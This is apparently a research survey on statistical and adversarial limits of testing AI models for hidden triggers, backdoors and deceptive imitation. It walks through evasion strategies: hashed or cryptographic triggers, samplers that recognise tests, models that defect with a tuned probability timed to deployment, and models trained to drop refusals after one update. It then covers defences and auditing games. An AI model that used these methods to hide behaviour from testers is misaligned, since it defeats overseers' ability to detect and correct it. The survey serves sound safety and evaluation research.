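Adaptive choice did not improve the error exponent in the previous section, where both policies were known and the tester made many queries. Here, when the tester can choose a set, basing that choice on earlier samples removes the dependence on n from two of the three problems. With ordinary samples there is nothing to adapt, because every query is the same request for another sample.

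Kamath's proof of the lower bound shows why. Both distributions assign probability only to the same unknown subset of the outcomes, whose size is a random power of two. In one case, both are uniform on the subset. In the other, the first distribution multiplies the uniform probabilities by 1 + γ on a random half of the subset and by 1 − γ on the rest, and the second distribution does the reverse. If the tester's query set contains at most one member of the subset, the reply has the same probabilities in both cases. If it contains a great many, the tester learns very little from the reply, because it does not know which members belong to which half. Only query sets that contain a few members are informative. With n = 2^100, the subset has about 100 possible sizes, and any given query set is informative for only a few of them.

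The non-adaptive algorithm of Kamath and Tzamos deals with this by guessing a set size. It picks a random power of two, draws a random set of that size, and samples from the set repeatedly to check whether any single outcome reveals a difference between the two distributions. It then repeats the process with a new guess. An adaptive tester given the same pair of distributions can draw two outcomes from one of them and condition both distributions on those two. The outcomes are certain to lie in the subset, however small it is, and half the time they come from opposite halves.

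*An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (2017) measures adaptivity in rounds. A tester submits queries in batches, and each batch may depend on the answers to earlier ones. The simple version of the pair test needs two batches, and so only one round of adaptivity, because the tester can make all the draws first and then all the comparisons. Kamath observes that the best identity tester, by Falahatgar and colleagues, also works with one round, so "a single round of adaptivity extracts the full power of adaptive conditional samples" for identity testing. Nobody knows how many rounds equivalence testing needs to get from log n down to log log n.

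For someone testing a model, this would mean that the practical gain comes from designing a second batch of queries after seeing the answers to the first. A long chain of queries, each depending on the last, may add little. However, the theorem covers only identity testing with arbitrary conditioning. A conversation in which the system reveals a new code at every turn would need a new round for every code.

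### Properties that stay hard

Some properties of distributions are much harder to test than equality with a reference. Chakraborty and colleagues show that for some, even an adaptive tester needs a number of conditional samples proportional to n, which is about 10^30 when n = 2^100. They prove this by converting properties of long bit strings that are known to be as hard to test as possible into properties of distributions.

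They also prove that an adaptive tester can check any label-invariant property with a number of queries polynomial in log n. A property is label-invariant if it stays the same when the outcomes are renamed, such as how many outcomes ever occur or how far the distribution is from uniform. Whether a model's answers are acceptable is not label-invariant, because renaming a harmful answer as a harmless one changes the verdict, so the guarantee does not cover it. Identity testing is not label-invariant either and is still easy, so the lack of a guarantee does not show that testing for acceptable answers is hard.

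### A test of real samplers

In *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, Chakraborty and Meel (2019) turned the pair comparison into a program called Barbarik. It tests samplers, which are programs meant to return a random solution to a logical formula, with every solution equally likely. Engineers use them to generate test cases for software and circuits. Testers can't ask a sampler to choose between two particular solutions, so Barbarik rewrites the formula. It draws one solution from the sampler under test and one from a trusted uniform sampler. It then builds a new formula with extra variables, so that every solution to the new formula corresponds to one of these two, and each of the two has the same large number of corresponding solutions. Finally, it runs the sampler on the new formula and checks whether the two come up about equally often.

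Chakraborty and Meel tested three samplers on 101 formulas with up to about 2^90 solutions. They set Barbarik to accept a sampler, with probability at least 0.9, if every solution's probability was within 60% of the uniform value, and to reject it, also with probability at least 0.9, if the total variation distance from uniform was at least 0.45. Barbarik rejected two of the samplers, QuickSampler and SearchTreeSampler, on all 101 formulas, using no more than 250 samples each time. It accepted the third, UniGen2, on all 101, using 1,729,750 samples per formula. In an earlier comparison, other researchers had collected tens of thousands of samples from each sampler and failed to tell the three apart.

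The numbers differ so much because the test rejects after one lopsided pair but accepts only if the sampler passes every scheduled pair. The constants can also matter a lot. A test whose sample complexity doesn't depend on n still took 1.7 million samples, even though it only had to detect very large deviations.

*On Testing of Samplers* (2020) later extended the method to non-uniform targets with a tester called Barbarik2. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023) reports a tester whose query complexity is exponentially lower than Barbarik2's.

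Barbarik's guarantee for rejecting bad samplers depends on the non-adversarial sampler assumption, which is that the sampler will sample from the rewritten formula as it would from the original restricted to two solutions. A sampler that recognized rewritten formulas could sample evenly from those and unevenly from everything else, and would pass. Chakraborty and Meel randomize part of the rewriting to make the new formula harder to guess, and they take Barbarik's consistent rejections as support for the assumption. The assumption seems reasonable for ordinary buggy software, but an imitator that can recognize a test violates it by definition, so the guarantee does not cover the case that matters most for alignment.

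### Fixing the start of an answer

*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens and applies distribution testing to it. The model produces an answer one token at a time, and each token's distribution depends on the tokens before it. If the interface lets a tester write the first few words of an answer and have the model continue, the completed answer is a sample from the answer distribution restricted to answers that start with those words. Adar (2025) calls this restriction a prefix condition in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*.

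The tester doesn't need to assume the model is non-adversarial here, as long as the model has no memory or hidden reasoning outside the text. Whatever it writes after a given start is by definition a sample from its conditional distribution, even if it would never have written that start itself. But if a system reasons privately before answering, and the interface inserts the tester's words after that reasoning, the reasoning may not fit those words, and the result is no longer a conditional sample.

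The results in the table assume that the tester can condition on any set of outcomes, so they do not directly apply to a tester that can condition only on prefixes. Such a tester cannot isolate a pair of long answers, because the two usually diverge early and an enormous number of other answers begin with any prefix they share. Adar notes that prefix, interval and subcube conditions (which restrict each position in the string separately) suit a method that estimates the probability of an outcome by repeatedly splitting the domain, but pair conditions do not. For an answer, this method estimates each token's probability given the earlier tokens and multiplies the results.

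Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, study how many queries are needed with this kind of access to estimate the distance between two models' answers to within ±γ. This is harder than telling equal distributions from γ-far ones. For answers of ℓ tokens with at most k choices for each next token, their method needs about ℓ²k/γ² queries, and they prove that no method can succeed with fewer than about ℓk/γ², up to logarithmic factors. If the interface also reports the probability of every possible next token, ℓ/γ² queries are enough, and this is the best possible. With 500 tokens, 30 choices for each and γ = 0.1, the formulas give about 750 million queries without the probabilities and 50,000 with them.

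The length ℓ of an answer is proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so these query counts grow with log n. Even testing whether two distributions are equal or far apart takes at least about ℓ/log ℓ queries with prefix access. The lower bound of Price and colleagues uses a pair of models that produce the same fixed token except with probability about 1/ℓ at each position, when they branch off into something informative. Looking at any one position therefore reveals only about 1/ℓ as much as a full answer would. Prefix access still requires far fewer queries than ordinary sampling, which takes on the order of 2^(ℓ/2) samples to test distributions over strings of ℓ bits.

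Price and colleagues developed the method because the software that runs a model can change its answers even if the weights stay the same. They measured the distance between two widely used serving programs, vllm and sglang, running identical weights of a small Qwen model. They also compared different implementations of one part of the computation. As they averaged over more repetitions, the estimated distance kept shrinking toward the noise level for two settings that turned out to run the same code, but settled at a positive value for two that differed.

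An identity test that compares a possible imitator with a reference detects any sufficiently large difference, including one caused by rounding numbers differently. A rejection shows that the system is not the reference, but finding out whether the difference has anything to do with alignment takes further work. An acceptance applies only to the prompt that the tester used.

### Why the gains stop at one prompt

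The pair test cannot find the one prompt in a million on which an imitator departs from π0. This follows directly from the definitions. The probabilities of all answers to one prompt add up to 1, so an imitator that makes some answers too likely must make others too unlikely, and the pair test looks for one of each. No such constraint connects different prompts, because π(·|x) and π(·|x′) each add up to 1 separately. An imitator can therefore depart wildly from π0 on x without changing its answers to x′.

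Treating the prompt and the answer as a single random outcome, with the prompt drawn from D, does not get around this with an ordinary interface. The distance between the two policies' joint distributions is then d_D, the fixed-distribution distance from the first section. Conditioning on a set of prompts gives the tester nothing new, because the tester already chooses the prompts. Conditioning on a set of answers would be very powerful, because the tester could request a random exchange in which the model gives a harmful answer and get a trigger without searching. But an ordinary interface does not allow such requests. The tester can only draw prompts, read the answers and discard the harmless ones, which is the random search from the first section.

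Conditional sampling therefore helps a tester check whether the long answers to a suspicious prompt differ from a reference, though the tester must find that prompt some other way. A rare but harmful continuation may become easy to see once the tester fixes the right opening words of the answer.

### Choosing from a pool of natural inputs

Active testing is a closer model for choosing among prompts. *Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) introduced it for functions that label each input 0 or 1. The tester wants to know whether the function has some property or is far from every function that has it, where distance is the share of inputs under D whose labels would have to change. The tester first collects a large pool of unlabeled inputs from D, which takes little effort, and then chooses which of them to label, which takes much more. The tester may not invent inputs.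 In the paper's medical example, a researcher can order an expensive test for any patient in a database but cannot ask whether a made-up patient has the disease. Acharya and colleagues consider active testing similar in spirit to conditional sampling but not directly comparable to it.

How much the tester gains from choosing queries depends on the property being tested. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the tester wants to know whether the inputs labeled 1 form at most d intervals. An active tester needs a number of labels that does not depend on d. A passive tester, who must get a label for every input drawn, needs about √d labels under a uniform D, and learning the function takes about d. The active test relies on noise sensitivity, or how often the label changes when the input moves slightly. A large pool contains many inputs that lie close together, and the tester can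 request labels for just those.

Active testing helps less for classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary in m dimensions. Under a Gaussian distribution, an active tester needs at least about m^(1/3) labels and a passive one about √m, while a tester who can invent inputs needs only a constant number. Balcan and colleagues also consider dictator functions, which copy one of their m input bits. Telling a dictator function from a random function takes on the order of log m labels in both the active and the passive model, as many as it takes to learn which bit the function copies.

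A pool of real user prompts fits this model, with a prompt labeled 1 if the system misbehaves on it. The result for intervals is somewhat encouraging if misbehavior occurs in clusters of similar prompts, since the tester could then look near the suspicious ones. An isolated trigger has no such cluster around it. As Balcan and colleagues point out, the definition of active testing also requires the tester to accept a function that has the property everywhere except on inputs with probability zero under D. The tester must therefore pass an imitator whose triggers never occur in natural traffic. Unlike the medical researcher, someone testing a language model can write any prompt, and reaching such a trigger requires writing prompts that don't occur in that traffic.

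## Theory: what searching for a rare trigger costs

A tester who can write any prompt has an enormous number to choose from. The number of attempts needed to find one that exposes an imitator depends on how rare such prompts are and on how much the tester learns from each failed attempt about where to look next.

### When failed attempts help

Suppose a program unlocks when a user enters a secret four-byte password. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^4 = 4,294,967,296 possible passwords. If the program displays only "wrong" after each incorrect guess, each failed attempt eliminates one password, and the search can take up to that many tries. Adapting doesn't help the user, because the only sensible next step after "wrong" is to try the next password on the list.

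Now suppose the program also shows how many bytes at the start of the guess are correct. The user finds the first byte in at most 256 tries, keeps it, and goes on to the second. The whole password takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. Adapting is essential here because the user can't test the second byte before knowing the first. If the program instead marked every correct byte in the guess, adapting would be unnecessary again, because a fixed list of 256 guesses, each repeating one byte four times, would reveal the whole password.

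The imitators in the earlier examples differ in a similar way. A tester can get the secret from the one with a serial number by asking for it, but with the one that departs from π0 on one prompt in a million, the tester will see no difference from π0 until they try that prompt.

A trigger can also be a sequence of messages. A combination-lock automaton is a machine with a hidden sequence of L steps and k options at each step. A wrong step sends it back to the start, and it shows nothing unusual until someone enters the full sequence. Finding the sequence can take k^L attempts. The example goes back to Edward Moore's 1956 work on experiments with finite-state machines, and David Lee and Mihalis Yannakakis discuss it in their 1996 survey of methods for testing them.

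An imitator could work like this too. Suppose it misbehaves only after a user has raised five particular topics in the right order, and there are 20 topics to choose from. An interactive tester may need 20^5 = 3.2 million conversations to find the sequence. If the imitator's tone changed slightly after each correct topic, 5 × 20 = 100 conversations would be enough. With a sixth topic, the tester may need 64 million conversations without the tone changes, but 120 would be enough with them.

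A trained neural network may well give such hints, for example by reacting weakly to phrases that resemble its trigger. But nothing guarantees this, so a worst-case bound has to allow for imitators that give none.

### A lower bound for adaptive testers

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, preprint, February 2026) proves such a bound. The tester must estimate how much harm a system will do in deployment. A share ε of inputs carry the trigger in testing, and a share δ carry it in deployment. Each answer has a loss between 0 and 1. A safe model has the same average loss on all inputs. An unsafe model gives the same answers as the safe one except on inputs with the trigger, where its average loss is higher by L. Its deployment risk, which is its average loss in deployment, is therefore δL higher than the safe model's.

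The unsafe model computes a hash function h that assigns each prompt a number between 0 and 1, and a prompt is a trigger if its number is below ε. To make the triggers unpredictable, Srivastava draws h at random from an m-wise independent family, where m is the number of queries the tester may make. In such a family, the numbers assigned to any m different prompts are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

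Polynomials with m random coefficients over a finite field (a finite number system in which division works) form such a family. With m = 2, the polynomial is a straight line. Exactly one line passes through any two points with different horizontal positions, so every pair of values at two prompts is equally likely, and knowing the value at one prompt doesn't help predict the value at the other. With m coefficients, every combination of values at any m prompts is equally likely. The model only has to store the coefficients, not a list of triggers.

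Whatever the tester has seen so far, each new prompt is therefore a trigger with probability ε. The expected number of triggers among m queries is at most mε, and the probability of hitting at least one cannot exceed the expected number. This step is called a union bound, and it gives

P(at least one trigger in m queries) ≤ mε

For m different prompts, the exact probability that at least one is a trigger is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. Srivastava gives this formula only for independent random draws, but it also holds for different prompts that a tester chooses adaptively, because each has the same probability of being a trigger whatever the earlier results. No adaptive search therefore does better than random sampling against a trigger placed this way.

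The rest of the proof turns this into a bound on the tester's error on the hardest model in the class. The argument so far concerns a randomly chosen model, and Yao's minimax principle connects the two. A tester's error on the hardest model is at least as large as its average error over any mixture of models, because a maximum is never below an average, so the proof only needs one mixture on which every tester does badly. Srivastava uses a fair coin to choose between the safe model and an unsafe one with randomly placed triggers.

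If no query hits a trigger, the two models produce identical transcripts, and the tester has to give the same estimate for both. Averaged over the placement of the triggers, their deployment risks differ by εL, so one estimate can't be close to both. Srivastava shows that the average error is then at least a quarter of this gap. Since the tester misses every trigger with probability at least 1 − mε, any adaptive tester has a worst-case expected error of at least

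(εL / 4)(1 − mε)

The proof treats the two models as equally likely after a transcript without a hit, although such a transcript is slight evidence for the safe model, as in the one-in-a-million example. Ignoring this evidence has a negligible effect when mε is small, which is also the only case in which the bound is very informative.

A hash scatters the triggers without any pattern, so prompts similar to a trigger are no more likely than others to be triggers. Practical defenses against backdoors often rely on a pattern. Some look for a cluster of unusual internal activations, and others change an input slightly to see whether the output changes. For several such defenses, Srivastava explains which assumption the hashed trigger violates. Srivastava also notes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have triggers like this.

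For independent draws with ε = 0.001, a tester needs 1,000 queries on average to hit the first trigger. With 2,996 queries, the chance of hitting at least one is 95%, and with 4,606 it is 99%. Srivastava writes that 95% detection "requires" 2,996 queries, but proves only that this many are enough, and 2,995 would also be enough. At ε = 0.000001, a 95% chance takes about three million queries.

### How much harm a missed trigger can do

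The bound is weak. Srivastava also proves that if a hash places the triggers at random, they are on average exactly as common in deployment as in testing, whatever the two distributions look like. The error forced on the tester is therefore only of order ε. With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and 125 queries, the bound is about 0.0002.

A tester who makes no queries and always reports the safe model's risk does nearly as well. This estimate is exact when the coin selects the safe model and off by εL on average when it selects an unsafe one, so its average error is εL/2. Under the bound, testing could reduce this error by at most a little more than half. The bound therefore does not show that an adaptive tester can overlook a large average risk.

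A small average loss can still mean many failures in a widely used system. With ε = 0.000001 and a billion queries a day, users would hit a trigger about 1,000 times a day, while the average loss per query would rise by no more than one in a million. A tester with an automatic judge could probably run the three million queries needed to find such a trigger with 95% probability. At one in a billion, users would still hit a trigger about once a day, and the tester would need three billion queries. Some methods estimate a failure rate without finding a failure, using how close the model came to failing, but the answers of a model with a hashed trigger contain no near misses.

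An imitator can also exploit the difference in scale without any trigger. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that cannot tell testing from deployment and misbehaves at random, with the same small probability on every query. Suppose there are N queries in testing and M in deployment, and the developers discard the model if it misbehaves even once in testing. If it behaves well on each query with probability p, its chance of passing the test and then misbehaving at least once in deployment is

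p^N (1 − p^M)

This probability is largest when p^M = N/(N + M). If testing and deployment are equally long, the best such model succeeds 25% of the time. If deployment is a thousand times longer than testing, it succeeds 99% of the time. A test ten times as long as deployment would reduce its success rate to 3.5%, but no developer could run such a test for a popular system.

### Rare in tests, common in deployment

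Average risk can be large if δ is much greater than ε. This happens easily when the tester takes inputs from a fixed distribution. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, driven by someone who lives where it snows all the time. For a tester who draws m random inputs, Srivastava proves that the worst-case expected error is at least

(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m

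With ε = 0.001, δ = 1 and 100 test drives, this is 0.23L, more than a thousand times the minimum error set by the adaptive bound at the same ε.

A tester who chooses the conditions can avoid this error by driving in snow. A trigger that is common in deployment can stay rare in that tester's inputs only if the tester does not think of it or cannot produce it. More imagination might solve the first problem but would not help with the second.

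In Christiano's RSA-2048 counterexample, a model misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody has published these factors, but the model can check any candidate pair with a single multiplication. Even a tester that understands this rule perfectly can't write the triggering input unless it can factor the number. But someone may publish the factors one day, and a deployed model could then encounter them in a news article.

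Once the factors are public, testers can use them too. But by then the model is already in use, and the article may reach it before anyone repeats the test. The thought experiment therefore depends on timing as well as on the difficulty of factoring.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* generalizes the RSA-2048 example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. In a milder case, a model trained on a lot of web text may be able to infer roughly when that text was written, and could misbehave only when its input seems to come from a later time. A tester can type a future date into a prompt, but may find it much harder to write a convincing week of news from the following year. Finding a trigger can be harder still if nobody knows whether any input satisfies the condition. With RSA-2048, the adversary at least knows that the factors exist, and could use this to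 argue that the model is dangerous without producing them.

Srivastava proves a theorem about triggers of this kind using a trapdoor one-way function. Such a function f is easy to compute, but finding a u that gives a particular value f(u) is infeasible without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input to the model is a pair (x, u), which is a trigger if f(u) = x. Random n-bit strings satisfy this with probability 2^−n, or about 3 × 10^−39 for n = 128. Someone who holds the trapdoor can compute a matching u for any x, and so can make every deployment input a trigger. In this construction, ε is practically 0 and δ is 1. Srivastava concludes that a tester limited to polynomial time has only a negligible advantage in telling the unsafe model from a safe one.

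The theorem holds only if the tester cannot compute f forwards. A tester who could would pick any u, compute x = f(u) and submit the pair, which is a trigger by construction. Srivastava states this condition explicitly. The condition is demanding, because in ordinary public-key cryptography anyone can compute the forward direction and only the inverse is secret. If f itself has to be secret, the trapdoor adds little. A long random password in every deployment prompt would hide the trigger from a black-box tester just as well, without any assumption about one-way functions. The RSA-2048 example is stronger in this respect, since it works even if the tester knows the model's entire rule.

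The trapdoor construction also needs someone who holds the secret to put triggers into the inputs during deployment. An attacker who planted the trigger could do that. An imitator that came out of ordinary training would have nobody to do it, and would have to rely on information that becomes available only after the test, such as a published factorization or news of later events.

### Checking each input as it arrives

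Access to the weights does not always solve the problem either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible in general under standard cryptographic assumptions. ARC replies that a defender may not need to decide in advance whether a model has a backdoor, and can instead check whether each input is a trigger as it arrives. If the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, for example, the defender does not have to compute them, because the prompt would contain them.

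*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues) studies this idea as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker first picks an original function f that labels every input 0 or 1. A random draw from D determines the trigger. The attacker then picks a backdoored function f* that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to tell which. The defender can inspect the function's full description and sample its labels on other inputs.

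Defense is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use any input on which the functions disagree as the trigger. The defender would then have no way to tell which one was the original.

A defender with unlimited computing power can proceed as follows:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record how the suspect function labels them.
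2. Use these examples to predict the label of the incoming input.
3. Repeat both steps many times with fresh random inputs, and take a majority vote of the predictions.
4. Raise an alarm if the vote differs from the label that the suspect function actually gives.

This works because a sample of 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of containing any input on which f and f* disagree. Most of the predictions are therefore based on labels f would also have given, even if the defender has only f*. The vote then approximates f's answer to the incoming input, so the defender can detect f* when its answer differs from the vote.

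Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use, that is, the size of the largest set of inputs that those functions can label in every possible way. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.000001, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and, by their proof, the defender has roughly a 1.5% chance of a wrong verdict.

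A rarer trigger is harder to find in advance but easier to recognize when it arrives, because the defender can take a larger sample of inputs without hitting it. For neural networks, ARC puts d at around the number of parameters, so ε would have to be well below one in a billion for a model with a billion parameters. ARC considers this a reasonable assumption for deceptive alignment, because a model that misbehaved more often would have done so repeatedly during training, which would have removed the behavior.

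ARC nevertheless doubts that the defense would work against deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model would reason carefully about when to misbehave, so its trigger would not be random. A new model trained from scratch could also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first, and the result of the vote would then match the output of the model being checked.

The method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can do appreciably better than chance against every function that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. The attacker's construction uses a secret key, which would let a defender easily tell the two functions apart. ARC takes this as a reason to examine a model's training as well as its finished weights. Efficient defenses exist for some simpler classes of functions. For small decision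 trees with uniformly random inputs, defense takes no longer than running a single tree.

Srivastava also considers a tester with white-box access, who uses a probe on the model's internal activations to flag inputs that have set off the trigger. The number of samples needed to estimate the deployment risk then depends on the probe's accuracy instead of on ε. But the tester must know that accuracy, which is hard to measure without examples of the trigger, and must have a sample of real deployment inputs. The proof also has a gap, because its estimate of the average loss on flagged inputs is treated as if it used all the test samples, although the probe may flag very few of them if triggers are rare.

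### What a later update can change

Even a tester who could try every possible prompt would learn only about the model as it is now. Developers often train a model further after testing it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of black-box testing can guarantee good behavior after such an update.

The theorem concerns a set of forbidden pairs, each an input and an answer that the model must not give to it. A model is aligned in the static sense if it never produces a forbidden pair. It is robustly aligned with respect to some update data if this remains true after one step of gradient descent on those data, whatever the step size. The theorem is that static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and that no black-box test can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries. Under mild technical conditions, it holds for any nonempty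 forbidden set and any nonempty update data, including completely harmless data.

Two networks can behave identically and still respond differently to training, as an example with two weights shows. The network multiplies its input x by w1 and then by w2, so its output is w2·w1·x. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every x, so no query can distinguish them. But a small gradient step changes the product w2·w1 in proportion to w1² + w2², which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second, so the same update changes the second network's behavior about fifty times as much.

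In a larger network, the weights form matrices. Multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse leaves every output unchanged, but it changes both the direction and the size of the update. Bakman and colleagues show that, with a suitable matrix, a single update on given data can produce a given forbidden answer. They add in a two-page summary that if the hidden layer has width h, one update can bring out up to h − 1 forbidden pairs at once, so wider networks can hide more.

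To test whether this can happen in real language models, Bakman and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to refuse harmful requests with their current weights but answer them after one simulated gradient step on 32 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They then performed a real gradient step and measured how often each model responded safely to the 500 harmful instructions in AdvBench. They also tried the step with other data, including the Dolly instruction dataset and GSM8K math problems.

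| Safe responses on AdvBench | Original Llama | Fragile Llama | Original Mistral | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| After a step on the same 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| After a step on other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| After a step on Dolly | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| After a step on GSM8K | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

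Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original. The hidden behavior still appeared when the update used different but similar data, but a step on math problems mostly failed to bring it out. Similar training produced models that, only after an update, gave false answers to trivia questions or revealed information they had supposedly unlearned. The method did not work with the smallest step size that Bakman and colleagues tried. According to the summary, the failure persists over hundreds of update steps.

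Bakman and colleagues produced these models on purpose, and their experiment does not show that ordinary training creates similar ones. But earlier studies they cite found that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, so there is some reason for concern even without an attacker.

A tester who knows the next update in advance can apply it to a copy of the model and run an ordinary black-box test on the updated copy. If customers can fine-tune the model on their own data, the tester has to search over possible updates as well as prompts.

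## Controlled experiments with chosen inputs and planted behaviors

The theorems don't settle how far the worst input differs from the average one for real models, or whether a model's ordinary answers help reveal its triggers. Experimenters can study both questions on models whose differences they know, either because they have two models to compare or because they planted a behavior themselves.

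### Making two models disagree

If two models each read 99% of handwritten digits correctly, they agree on at least 98% of them. Showing them more digits of the same kind therefore reveals little about how they differ. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) searched for images on which such models disagree, to find out which model recognizes images most like a human does.

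Suppose the aim is an image that model A reads as a 7 and model B reads as a 3. Write pA(7|x) for the probability that A gives to image x containing a 7. The search maximizes the score

c(x) = min{ pA(7|x), 1 − pA(3|x), pB(3|x), 1 − pB(7|x) }

which is high only if A is confident of a 7 and no 3 while B is confident of the reverse. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the score. One published example took 373 steps. Golan and colleagues counted a search as successful if the score reached 0.75. On such an image, A gives a 7 a probability of at least 0.75, and B gives it at most 0.25. If each model answered at random according to its own probabilities, the total variation distance between their answers would be at least 0.5, and a tester could tell from a single answer which model was responding at least 75% of the time.

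The digit experiment compared nine models in all 36 possible pairs. For each pair, the team tried to generate 90 images, one for every ordered choice of two different digits, though some searches never reached the required score. Thirty people then judged 720 of the images along with 100 ordinary test digits. Many images that two conventional classifiers confidently labeled as different digits looked meaningless to people. Over all 820 images, the best predictor of human judgments was a generative model, which classifies an image by how probable it would be as an example of each digit. On the ordinary digits alone, this model predicted human judgments less well than the conventional classifiers. In a second experiment, with seven models that classify small photographs, the model that scored best overall again did not score best on ordinary images.

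In both experiments, ordinary inputs would thus have favored a different model. The ranking on chosen images still doesn't suit every purpose, since a program that reads postal codes will rarely receive anything like optimized noise.

The method's search needs no correct answers, because if two models give incompatible readings of an image, at least one is wrong. People only have to judge the finished image. But a flaw that both models share produces no disagreement, so a tester who compares a suspect model with an earlier version from the same developer could miss bad behavior that both versions learned.

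*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to nine language models, ranging from simple counts of two-word sequences to GPT-2. One hundred native English speakers saw pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the sentence in each pair that they were more likely to come across. When the team paired sentences from Reddit comments at random, the models mostly gave the same sentence the higher probability, and they did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices.

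The team then selected pairs of Reddit sentences that two models ranked in opposite orders. For example, GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". A model called ELECTRA did the reverse, and all ten people who saw the pair agreed with ELECTRA. On pairs like this, six of the nine models predicted each person's choices significantly less accurately than other participants' choices did. When the team replaced words to sharpen the disagreement, all the models except GPT-2 fell short of that human benchmark.

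On these pairs, each human choice agrees with exactly one of the two models, so the models' average accuracy is 50% however good they both are. The results show which model is closer to human judgment, but not how often either fails in ordinary use.

Golan and colleagues also asked people to choose between a natural sentence and a rewritten version that a model rated as at least equally probable. People systematically preferred the natural sentence, so every model scored below chance. The method worked even when a strong model was paired with a fairly weak one and the search looked for sentences that the strong model would accept and the weak one would reject. This is encouraging for testers whose only trusted reference is less capable than the suspect model.

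### Detecting a changed model

These searches used the probabilities that the models assign, but customers of a commercial language model often see only its text. The provider can also change the model without telling them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect such changes from the first token of each answer, using prompts chosen for their sensitivity to them.

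The method sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, to zero or as low as possible. The model then picks the token with the highest score. If one token leads by a wide margin, it still leads after a slight change to the weights, so repeating the prompt doesn't reveal the change. If two tokens are tied for the highest score, the model alternates between them at random, and a tiny change can break the tie and make the output constant. Chauvin and colleagues call a prompt with such a tie a border input. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes for prompts with a single leading token but grows without limit for border inputs, for almost every direction of change. Rounding and small variations between runs make exact ties common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur.

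To find border inputs, the tester sends many random short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one output. The tester then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. Later checks use five border inputs with three samples each. The procedure requires one round of adaptivity, as do the best identity tests with conditional samples.

With only three samples per prompt, an unchanged model with two tied tokens gives the same token all three times in 25% of cases, which looks just like a broken tie. If the prompts behave independently, the chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

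Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on nine open models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, which they altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. They measured performance by the ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered model gets a higher change score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, border inputs reached 0.9, and the next-best black-box method, which compares longer samples of text, reached 0.61. Raising that method's result to 0.88 cost $67 a year. The two methods also use different statistics, so the choice of prompts may not explain the entire gap.

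On commercial services, a search with up to 2,000 one-token prompts and no spending on extra reasoning tokens found at least one border input for 76% of the 131 endpoints tested. In an earlier trial, the team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests for one model to another. The other seven had no similar confirmation, so the trial does not establish a false-alarm rate.

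The benchmark included models that had received a single training step on one example, and the AUC for these was still 0.87. Planting a hidden behavior normally takes much more training, so border inputs would probably reveal the change even if the trigger never appeared and the model's ordinary answers all stayed the same. The benchmark did not test this directly, because it contained no planted triggers. Like any identity test, this one would also flag a harmless update. The tester also needs reference samples from before the change, which do not exist if the model was an imitator from the start.

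### Auditing games

A tester without a comparison model has to recognize a hidden behavior from the tested model alone. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and others try to identify it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two games from 2025. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests. People can play each game only once because they then know the answer. Later researchers have therefore used AI agents as auditors.

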